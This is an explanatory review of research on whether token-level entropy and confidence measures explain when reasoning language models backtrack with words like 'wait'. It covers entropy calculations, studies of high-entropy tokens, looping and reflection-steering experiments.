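# Token-level uncertainty as the driver of backtracking in reasoning models

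## What are token-level uncertainty and backtracking?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Token-level uncertainty is how spread out those probabilities are at one point in the text. It is low when one token has nearly all of the probability and higher when several tokens share it. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They backtrack when they leave their current line of working, or an answer they have just proposed, and rework it, often after a word such as "wait" or "hmm".

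Some researchers think a reasoning model goes back over its work when its token probabilities show uncertainty, whether or not it has made a mistake. Testing this idea requires defining both terms carefully, because papers use "uncertainty" for at least five quantities and "backtracking" for several behaviours.

### How a model picks the next token

At each position, the model uses the question and the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a number T, the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each of these values by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at any position where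 more than one token had a non-negligible probability.

Shannon entropy measures the spread with a single number:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of a token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Natural logarithms give H in nats. Some papers, including *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), use base-2 logarithms and report H in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

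Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of options, which is easier to picture than H itself. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain in *LLM Probability Concentration* that if exp(H) is 6, the distribution is exactly as uncertain as the roll of a fair six-sided die, regardless of how many tokens it covers or how unevenly the probability is spread among them. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) uses the same quantity at each step under the name perplexity.

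Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 and is about to begin the sentence that states the result. It gives "So" a probability of 0.4, "Thus" 0.3, "Therefore" 0.2 and "Hence" 0.1. The −p ln p terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy H is about 1.28 nats and exp(H) is about 3.6. The model is nearly as uncertain about the next word as it would be with four equally likely options.

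Now suppose that the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.88 and "So" the remaining 0.12. The entropy terms are 0.112 and 0.254, so H is about 0.37 and the effective number of options is 1.4. Most of the entropy comes from "So", the less likely token. If the same 0.12 were spread evenly over twelve tokens, H would rise to about 0.67, even though the probability of "Wait" would not change. Entropy therefore depends on how the remaining probability is spread as well as on the probability of the chosen token.

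In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, answer problems from a hard mathematics competition and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, or roughly two effective options. A position where "Wait" has a probability of 0.88 and one other token has 0.12 would be well above the median but outside the top fifth.

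Wang and colleagues also stress that entropy is a property of a position, not of a word. The model may write "Wait" at one position where it had hardly any alternative and at another where "Wait" was one of five plausible candidates. A threshold like 0.672 doesn't carry over from one set-up to another, since the temperature changes the distribution. Halving T changes the probabilities of "So", "Thus", "Therefore" and "Hence" to roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and lowers H from 1.28 to 1.08. Yang and colleagues dropped the least likely tokens before computing entropy, which also lowers it. They found that the average number of options usually shrinks as a text goes on, whatever the task, so comparisons between early and late positions need to correct for this.

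### What backtracking looks like

The text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace. In many models a pair of tags marks it off from the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, puts its length at anything from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) divides the trace into chunks, each with an intermediate answer of its own, and notes that marker words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" often stand at the joins. An invented example, for the question of what 17 × 24 is:

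> 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so the answer is 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. So it is 340 + 68, which gives 408. Checking the sum: 340 + 68 is 408, yes. Hmm, let me try another way. 17 × 25 is 425, and 425 − 17 is 408. The answer is 408.

After 398, the model backtracks and changes its answer. "Checking the sum" is reflection without backtracking, because the model rechecks an earlier step and keeps it. After "Hmm", the model backtracks again, setting aside a proposed answer and reworking the problem, but it reaches the same answer. Reflection is the broader term and covers all of these passages, since in each the model checks or reconsiders something it has already written.

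DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, broke off in the middle of a problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" (reprinted in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). But the most common kind of backtracking seems to be rework that returns to the same answer. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied answer proposals, its term for sentences that state a candidate answer at which the model could plausibly stop. The study ran three open models of 32 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed that answer five to nine times on average before they finished.

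Whether those repeats count as backtracking depends on the definition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, separate reflection, in which the model revisits and verifies earlier steps, from backtracking, in which it abandons its path for another. In a model's internal activations, they found that the two differed only modestly from each other and much more from everything else the model was doing. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition that counts only lasting changes of answer, in which one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, a different one then leads for at least three, and the model finishes on the later one. By that rule, most of the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected contain no backtracking. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive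 Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, define backtracking as the explicit revision of an approach "when errors are detected", which already assumes what triggers it.

Backtracking here means leaving the current line of reasoning or proposed answer to rework it, even if the model reaches the same answer again. This definition is broader than those above and deliberately assumes nothing about the cause. Marker words such as "wait" are only a rough guide to backtracking. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that the internal features behind "wait" lead to different kinds of continuation, including restarting from the beginning, recalling prior knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

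### Sure of the next word, unsure of the answer

Calling a model "sure" is shorthand for saying that it assigns a probability near 1 to something, which could be the next word or the answer. In the example with "So", "Thus", "Therefore" and "Hence", the entropy is high because the model is unsure which word to use, but it is sure of its answer, since all four words lead to 408. In the example with "Wait" at 0.88, the next word is nearly settled, but it is a word that often opens a reconsideration. The model may be almost certain to write "wait" because it has little confidence in the answer it has just proposed, or it may be quite confident in the answer and write "wait" out of habit. The entropy at that position is 0.37 in both cases. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.88 as the average probability of "wait" in one small reasoning model.

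Papers call all of the following "uncertainty" or "confidence":

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | What it is uncertain about |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities at one position | Which token comes next |
| Mean entropy of a step or trace | Average of token entropy over a sentence, a short window or the whole trace | How open the choice of tokens was over that stretch |
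| Answer confidence | Probability of the current answer, or how often repeated runs agree on it | Which answer the model will give |
| Verbalised confidence | The model's own rating, in words or numbers, when a researcher asks for one | Whether the answer is right, as the model reports it |
| Latent confidence | A signal in the model's internal activations | Whether the answer is right, as far as the activations carry it |

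Researchers average token entropy over several positions because single positions are noisy. *ARES* (2025) notes that token entropy often reflects short-lived ambiguities over punctuation and function words. It found that averaging over a short window of tokens identified the tokens that mattered for the reasoning better than single positions did, but that windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the entire trace, with a separate average for the final answer. However, averaging hides where the uncertainty was. A 100-token passage with five positions at 1.28 nats and the rest at zero has a mean of 0.064 nats, and so does a passage with every position at 0.064. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem for whole solutions, where one that gets through several difficult decision points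 can score much like a routine one.

Measuring confidence in an answer needs a different procedure, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, warns that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. A common remedy is semantic entropy. Researchers have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. With five samples, the entropy ranges from zero when all the answers agree to 2.32 bits when they all differ. *Oops, Wait* (2026) instead tracks the probability of the answer along a single trace and finds a point where that probability jumps. Some uses of "wait" come before the jump, while the model is still exploring, and others come after it, in phrases like "Wait, but let me double-check".

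To measure verbalised confidence, Cheng and colleagues interrupted the trace after an answer proposal, appended a sentence asking for a rating from 0 to 9, and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. To derive latent confidence, they averaged the model's activations over 100 proposals with high ratings and over 100 with low ratings, then subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in activation space along which high and low confidence differ. Because the ratings determined the groups, latent confidence is not an independent check on verbalised confidence.

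The measures can disagree about the same model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence with two measures based on its probabilities, across 16 combinations of task and prompt. Confidence computed directly from token probabilities rose with stated confidence in 15 of them. Entropy over the answer options matched stated confidence less well, and the relationship often ran in the wrong direction. These were classification tasks and not long reasoning traces, but evidence of a link between backtracking and one measure in the table does not establish a link for the others.

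### Why the evidence comes from open models

Token entropy requires the full set of next-token probabilities at each position, and latent confidence also requires the activations. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) lists entropy among the methods that need a "white-box" model, one whose internals the researcher can inspect. The large commercial models mostly do not allow this. OpenAI gives developers a summary of the reasoning and withholds the raw tokens, and Anthropic states that the thinking text its models return is a summary. In mid-2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed token probability output as unsupported for the reasoning models.

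The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: the Qwen family, Olmo, and smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger one. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to work with its unedited trace. Many of the experiments use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot currently use the same measurements to check whether the results hold for the strongest hosted systems.

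### Two hypotheses about what sets off revision

According to the uncertainty hypothesis, a model revises when its uncertainty is high, and the correctness of the earlier text matters only through its effect on that uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues start from a version in which reasoning models represent their confidence internally and commit to an answer once it is high enough. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) offers a token-level version because "wait", "check" and "hold" are frequent in the stretches of a trace where entropy is highest.

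On the error hypothesis, a model revises because its earlier text contains a mistake and some process in the model responds to it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking* argues for this hypothesis using models that reason in their activations instead of in written words. On multiple-choice questions, the models changed their answer in 32% of runs. In 72% of those changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance, and 52% of the changes ended on the correct option. This is good evidence that those models tend to move away from a particular kind of tempting mistake. It cannot show that revision in general follows error, because the study's definition leaves out every case where a model reworks an answer and keeps it.

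The hypotheses are hard to separate because a model that is wrong is often also unsure. In the invented trace, the rework of 408 fits the uncertainty hypothesis, since there was no mistake to find. We can't tell which hypothesis the rework of 398 supports without knowing how confident the model was in 398 when it wrote "Wait". The hypotheses predict different behavior when a model has low confidence in a correct answer or high confidence in a wrong one. If uncertainty drives revision, the model should recheck the correct answers and leave the wrong ones unchanged. If error drives revision, it should do the opposite. The result also bears on whether backtracking is a form of self-monitoring, in which a system detects the state of its own thinking and acts on it.

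The uncertainty hypothesis also has a version for each row of the table. Low entropy at the position of "wait" counts against the version in which uncertainty about that word triggers backtracking, but it is compatible with the version in which low confidence in the answer makes "wait" nearly certain.

Both hypotheses could be wrong if models write "wait" mainly because they were trained to imitate texts that contain it or were rewarded for producing such texts. An experiment by Gandhi and colleagues makes this somewhat plausible. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, backtracked little and learned poorly from reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. When they first trained it on worked examples that included backtracking, it learned much better, and the improvement was just as large when every example ended in a wrong solution. The experiment measured how well the model learned afterwards, not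 when it backtracked, but it suggests that a model can pick up the form of backtracking, and benefit from it, from examples in which backtracking never led to the right answer.

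## Do words like "wait" appear where the next word is uncertain?

In the simplest version of the uncertainty hypothesis, a model writes "wait" where its token entropy is high. Several studies have listed the words found at such positions, and most of the lists include "wait". However, Ding and colleagues' small model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88, which suggests that entropy was low where it wrote the word.

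### Which words have high entropy

Wang and colleagues give the fullest list of high-entropy tokens. They sampled about a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, at temperature 1.0, as it answered the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each distinct token that appeared more than 100 times, then picked out the 100 tokens with the highest averages. "Wait" is one of them. So are "however" and "unless", which signal a contrast, "thus" and "also", which carry an argument forward, "since" and "because", and words that introduce a mathematical assumption, such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define". The 100 tokens with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas, which the preceding text largely determines.

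Studies of other models broadly agree. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) covers 45.9 million tokens from three models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy account for almost none of the total entropy, and the most frequent words in the top 20% are mainly transition words. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* shows the same pattern in the top 5%, where the frequent words include "wait". *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) compares whole sentences from Qwen2.5-Base-7B, a base model trained only to continue text. Sentences in which the model comments on its own work had a higher average entropy than the rest.

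Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions forks, because the token chosen there can send the solution in different directions. To test this, they set one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672, the cut-off for the top fifth, and another for the rest. They held one at 1 while varying the other. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced AIME scores far more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense, and gave much worse scores than raising it at the forks.

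Some of this asymmetry is expected, because a lower temperature changes almost nothing where one token already has almost all of the probability. Most positions outside the top fifth are like that. The experiment is still decent evidence that choices at high-entropy positions affect whether the model solves the problem. It is much weaker evidence about "wait", because the rule applied to one token in five regardless of the word.

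Wang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the final answer and reward correct ones, but let them learn only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 56.7 on AIME 2025 after this training, against 45.6 when it learned from every token. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way, and learning only from the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Much of the learning evidently takes place at high-entropy positions, but "wait" is only one of the many words that occur there, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

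### The base model is uncertain in the same places

If high entropy at "wait" reflected a habit of self-checking that reinforcement learning had produced, it should be weaker or absent in the base model. Wang and colleagues have related evidence, though from the 14-billion-parameter model and not the 8-billion one. They had the trained model answer questions from six mathematics benchmarks, then computed the entropy at every position in those answers under both the trained and base models. The highest-entropy fifth of positions under one model shared 86.67% of its positions with the highest-entropy fifth under the other, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

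The overlap suggests that most high-entropy positions come from the text itself. Wang and colleagues think pretraining gives most tokens low entropy because they follow familiar patterns of language, and leaves high entropy on the few that were hard to predict in the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning then mostly raises the entropy of tokens that already had high entropy.

But the figure pools all words, and "wait" is too rare to affect it much. The two models do not share about 13% of the positions in the top fifth, or 2% to 3% of all tokens, and every "wait" in the answers could be among them. Testing whether a base model is also unsure where "wait" appears would require the same comparison restricted to that word.

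### What a list of words leaves out

A word's average entropy doesn't show how much entropy varies between its occurrences. If "wait" averages 1 nat, every "wait" might have an entropy of 1 nat, or half might have 2 nats (equivalent to about seven equally likely options) and half zero. The difference matters for the uncertainty hypothesis because, in the second case, half of the "wait"s involve no uncertainty about the next word.

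Ranking in the top 100 also doesn't show what share of "wait"s fall at high-entropy positions, or what share of high-entropy positions hold a "wait". The second share must be small. A million tokens contain 200,000 positions in the top fifth by entropy, so even if "wait" occurred 5,000 times, always at one of those positions, it would fill only 2.5% of them. A model that reflected at every high-entropy position would spend most of its output reflecting.

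Most of the other words on the lists have nothing to do with reflection. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, none trained to write long reasoning traces. It highlights "For", "Given", "Since", "First" and "According" as words with high average entropy, all natural ways to begin a step. The paper computes entropy over only the 50 most likely tokens, so its values are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues'. In *MetaphorStar* (2026), a model that interprets images has high entropy at "therefore", "thus" and "but", and also at "the" and "is".

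Entropy is probably high at the start of a sentence or step because many continuations are possible there. "Wait" usually appears in that position too, so it would tend to have high entropy even if the model had no doubt about its work. A fair test would compare "wait" with other words that open a sentence.

High entropy also occurs in the middle of sentences. Da Luz and colleagues' method stops the model the first time entropy reaches 3 bits, the equivalent of eight equally likely options. In their examples it stopped after "Mayors are" and after "The constitution grants", where the uncertainty was about what to claim next. This seems more relevant to whether the reasoning is sound than a choice between "since" and "given", but a list that ranks words by entropy tends to miss it because the uncertain token is a different word each time.

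Some studies also filter the words before they count. *ARES* had a GPT model select the candidate tokens relevant to reasoning, which kept words such as "but", "however", "therefore" and "thus" and dropped letters, digits and placeholders. A token then counted as high-entropy only if it was both on the approved list and in the top 5% by entropy. This is a sensible way to build a training reward, which was its purpose, but it is circular as evidence about which words have high entropy, since only reasoning words could appear in the result. The count of 45.9 million tokens has a milder version of this problem, because its display of frequent words includes only complete English words, not numbers, symbols or word fragments.

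*AlgBench* (2026) has a different weakness, which is that its window is wide. It counts how often "wait", "but" and similar words occur within ten tokens of the highest- and lowest-entropy tokens in a response. If one token in twenty counted as high-entropy and these fell at random, about two-thirds of words would have one within ten tokens on either side. Counting around the lowest-entropy tokens as well gives some protection against chance, but a "wait" that the model was certain to write can still count as near a high-entropy token.

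### Mutual-information peaks measure something else

Another result concerns mutual information rather than uncertainty about the next word, though it looks like support for a link between "wait" and uncertainty. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the activations of six open reasoning models, token by token, on competition mathematics problems. It also recorded each model's activations when given the correct worked solution, then estimated the mutual information between the two sets of activations, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. The estimator was the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a measure of statistical dependence that is near zero when the two vary independently.

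Mutual information stayed fairly low and steady at most tokens and jumped at a few. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 5% of tokens were peaks, exceeding the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. When Qian and colleagues converted the activations at the peaks into the most likely next word, the common results included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore".

Entropy depends only on the model's next-token probabilities, whereas a mutual-information peak depends on the correct answer, which the model does not have. One can therefore be high when the other is low. When a model splits its probability among "So", "Thus", "Therefore" and "Hence", its entropy is high whether or not its activations carry information about the solution. The decoding step also kept only the most likely word, so at a peak decoded as "Wait", that word could have had a probability of 0.3 or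 0.99.

Qian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect peaks to help:

P(error) ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁)]

Here y is the correct answer, H(y) is its entropy, and hⱼ is the activation at token j. Each term in the sum is the information that one activation adds to the earlier ones. The more the activations reveal about the answer in total, the lower the ceiling on the error rate. But the experiment measured each token separately, and two peaks may carry the same information, in which case the second adds nothing to the sum. The experiment also covered only stretches of about 500 tokens, so the results probably describe the opening of a trace better than the repeated checks near its end.

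Their more direct test was to set the probability of the peak words to zero, which lowered accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Suppressing the same number of other tokens made little difference. When Ding and colleagues penalised "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay" in their model, accuracy barely changed and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The results may differ because the models differ, or because the word lists do. The peak words include "So" and "Therefore", which Ding and colleagues did not penalise, so suppressing the peak words removes ordinary ways of moving to the next step as well as ways of reflecting.

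### When "wait" is almost certain

Ding and colleagues collected 6,023 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the models trained on R1's output, and examined 492 instances of "wait" in the 100 responses that used it most. The word's average probability at those positions was 0.88. At that probability, entropy stays below Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.672 unless the remaining 0.12 is spread over more than a dozen tokens. The cut-off comes from a different model, so this is only a rough guide, but a typical "wait" in this sample was probably not a fork.

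The sample was the 100 responses with the most "wait"s, in which the model is most likely to have been stuck, so the average probability may be much lower in ordinary responses. Responses contained 106 marker words on average, and 37% of these were "wait", or about 39 per response. The 100 sampled responses should therefore have contained several thousand "wait"s, so the 492 are probably only some of them, and it is unclear how Ding and colleagues chose them. This average, too, can hide variation. If four in five "wait"s had a probability of 0.99 and the fifth had 0.44, the mean would still be 0.88.

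A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, looks quite different at first. *Oops, Wait* reports that the model's average probability for "Wait" as the first word after a paragraph break was 15% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 26% in those that ended in a wrong one. "Alternatively", "But", "Therefore" and "The" each had between 2% and 9%. On these figures, "Wait" is the most likely of several plausible first words.

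The two averages cover different sets of positions. *Oops, Wait* averages over all paragraph openings, including those where the model wrote something else, while Ding and colleagues average only over places where it wrote "wait". Suppose a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.9 at ten paragraph openings and 0.1 at ninety others. The average over all 100 openings is 0.18. The model will write "Wait" about 18 times, nine in each group, and the average over those 18 is 0.5. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that half of the "Wait"s had a probability of 0.9 and half had 0.1. The difference between 0.88 and 0.15 therefore overstates how much the models disagree, though the different positions probably don't account for all of it.

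Ding and colleagues also inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that contained none, and found that the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. The starting probability must have been about 0.01 or less, and if it was 0.0001, it rose to only about 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that one "wait" makes others more likely, but not that it is enough to set off a cascade.

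### Repetition can turn an uncertain choice into a certain one

Research on looping helps explain how a word can be uncertain early in a trace and nearly certain later. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-item sequence of text appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperature, with rates of 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues used and 37% for its 32-billion-parameter relative. Most models looped more on harder problems. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

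One of their explanations is that going back is easier to learn than going forward. They trained a small model from scratch on walks through a graph in which five paths lead away from a central point and only one reaches the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The model easily learned to go back but could not tell which of the five paths was right, so it should spread the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. That makes going back, at 0.3, the most likely move. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely move, and it did go back repeatedly.

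The model is uncertain at this point. With one option at 0.3 and five at 0.14, the entropy is 1.74 nats, far above Wang and colleagues' cut-off. In real reasoning traces, Pipis and colleagues found that next-token probabilities looked normal at the start of a loop and became increasingly concentrated as the text repeated. They reproduced this in the graph task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. The probability of going back then climbed towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those examples.

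A model can loop even when it is uncertain. In a second version of the task, all five paths were equally likely in training, and the trained model gave each a probability near 0.2. It still had slight preferences, and it favoured the same path on about 80% of consecutive visits to the centre. At temperature 0 the model kept returning to the same path, even though its entropy at the centre was close to the maximum for five options.

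If "wait" behaves like the move back to the start in the graph task, a model could write its first "wait" as one of several plausible continuations and its twentieth with a probability near 1. This is a guess, since the graph task contains no words. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, where loops are rare, and Ding and colleagues selected for responses full of "wait"s. Ding and colleagues also attribute 86% of their model's failures to excessive reflection or truncated responses, which fits a model that often gets stuck.

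There is reasonably good evidence that, in the larger models, "wait" tends to appear where several continuations are plausible, though probably not when a stuck model keeps repeating it. Most words that begin a new step have the same tendency, so high entropy at "wait" may reflect its position more than doubt. The tendency may also fail elsewhere, since *ARES* notes that "but" and "however" can appear with very low entropy at real turning points in the reasoning.

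## Is the model more uncertain just before it backtracks?

"Wait" often opens a sentence, where many words are possible, so high entropy at the word itself is weak evidence of doubt. The passage before it is a better place to look. If uncertainty triggers backtracking, the model should be less sure of its wording or its answer there than elsewhere. Three studies have looked for this kind of pattern, and their results differ, mostly because they measured different things.

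### Entropy is slightly higher in the step before a reflection

The most direct comparison comes from Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, which are school-level word problems. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and counted a step as a reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They computed the entropy at every token and compared the steps just before a reflection with all the others, 50,456 in total.

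| Entropy of the step | Before a reflection (16,582 steps) | Before any other step (33,874 steps) | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over its tokens | 0.734 | 0.599 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Highest single token | 2.401 | 2.028 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. AUROC, which is easier to interpret, is the chance that a randomly chosen step from the first group has higher entropy than a randomly chosen step from the second, so 0.5 means that neither group tends to have higher entropy. The last column is computed from the one before it using AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values are rough because this formula assumes that both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, while entropy cannot fall below zero and its distribution is probably skewed.

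An AUROC of 0.61 indicates a weak signal. A detector that flagged every step whose mean entropy was above the midpoint between the two averages would flag about 58% of the steps that precede a reflection, but also about 42% of the other steps. About 40% of the flagged steps would be followed by a reflection, compared with 33% of all steps.

The true difference may be larger, because the keyword labels are noisy. Yan and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, mark where reflections began in 1,000 traces. By this standard, only 65% of the steps the keywords picked out were the start of a reflection, and the keywords missed 41% of the starts. If these errors were unrelated to entropy, they would shrink the measured difference to a little over half its true size. Correcting for that would raise d for mean entropy to about 0.67 and the AUROC to about 0.68.

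Other features of the comparison could exaggerate the difference. A long step has more chances to contain one very uncertain token, so the highest entropy in a step depends partly on its length. Ordinary prose also tends to have higher entropy than arithmetic, where each digit follows from the last. If models tend to reflect after explaining something rather than after calculating, entropy would be higher before reflections even if the model were no more uncertain about its reasoning there. Reflections may also come in runs, so that many of the steps before a reflection are themselves reflections.

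The labels also appear inconsistent. For the same model on the same benchmark, 33% of steps in the entropy comparison come before a reflection, but the keywords flagged only 15.8% of steps in the audit. The paper does not explain the gap, but it may have counted reflections more broadly in one analysis than in the other.

### What the reflection direction adds

Yan and colleagues have two further lines of evidence, both based on what they call a reflection direction. Like Cheng and colleagues' latent-confidence direction, it is the difference between two averages of the model's activations, in this case the average at the first token of reflections and the average at the first token of other steps. Adding a multiple λ of this direction to the activations at the start of each step makes the model reflect more when λ is positive and less when λ is negative.

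The first evidence comes from a probe for correctness. Yan and colleagues measured how far the activations pointed along the reflection direction in each layer, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.77 for the Llama model, 0.85 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same DeepSeek series, and only 0.56 for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba. A classifier trained on the last layer's activations scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.56 on the same models. They argue that because uncertainty and correctness are correlated, a direction that predicts correctness must carry information about uncertainty, and they conclude that uncertainty triggers reflection.

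This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the activations come from the token that ends the reasoning trace, after every reflection has happened. The probe therefore can't show what state the model was in when it began to reflect. A direction that tracked mistakes would pass the same test, so the result fits the error hypothesis equally well. The comparison also favours the reflection direction, which uses every layer while the baseline uses only one. Random directions in every layer would be a fairer baseline.

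Yan and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of right answers a classifier finds with the share of its "right" verdicts that are correct. The probe scored 0.948 for the Llama model and 0.976 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But a classifier that called every answer right would score about 0.948 and 0.975, because these models answer about 90% and 95% of GSM8K questions correctly.

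The steering results are stronger, though they bear on a different question. The table gives accuracy and trace length on GSM8K.

| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Less reflection (λ = −0.96) | More reflection (λ = +0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 90.1% | 88.3%, traces 49% shorter | 90.3%, traces 124% longer |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 95.2% | 95.1%, traces 43% shorter | 94.8%, traces 185% longer |
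| QwQ, 32 billion | 96.5% | 96.4%, traces 32% shorter | 96.4%, traces 52% longer |

Much of the reflection on these easy questions evidently changes nothing. Reflection matters more on harder material and for the smallest model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, suppressing reflection lowered the Llama model's score by 3.8 points. The drop was 6.8 points on problems of medium difficulty and only 0.2 points on the hardest, which the model rarely solved either way. The 6.8-point figure is imprecise because there were only 41 medium problems.

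Steering shows that this direction controls how often the model reflects, but Yan and colleagues did not report how steering changed entropy or confidence, so we can't tell whether uncertainty does too. The direction may partly encode the word "wait", because they describe its source as the first token of the step, and in a reflection the model has often already written "Wait" at that point.

### Whole traces show no consistent link

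*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* tested whether traces with higher entropy are more likely to contain a change of strategy. The main experiments used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, on cryptic crosswords, competition mathematics, or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50 training steps and sampled eight responses per problem from each of 20 copies at four temperatures, producing 723,200 traces.

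A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting an idea or changing method. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 traces, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The humans agreed only moderately with each other (0.42).

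The study fitted a logistic regression using the average entropy of each whole trace, with a separate baseline for each problem, so it compared traces of the same problem.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Odds ratio for a shift, per standard deviation of entropy | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 2.05 | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 1.19 | about 0% | about 0% |
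| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 0.58 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| All three | 7.6% | 0.77 (p = 0.07) | 2.6% | 16.4% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that shifts are more likely in traces with higher entropy. In crosswords, one standard deviation more entropy roughly doubles the chance of a shift, from 1.2% to about 2.5%. In mathematics, it lowers the chance from 2.6% to about 1.6%. The pooled odds ratio for all three tasks is below 1, but its confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.02, which includes 1, or no effect. The study suggests that high-entropy traces in mathematics may wander aimlessly, with no clear plan to abandon.

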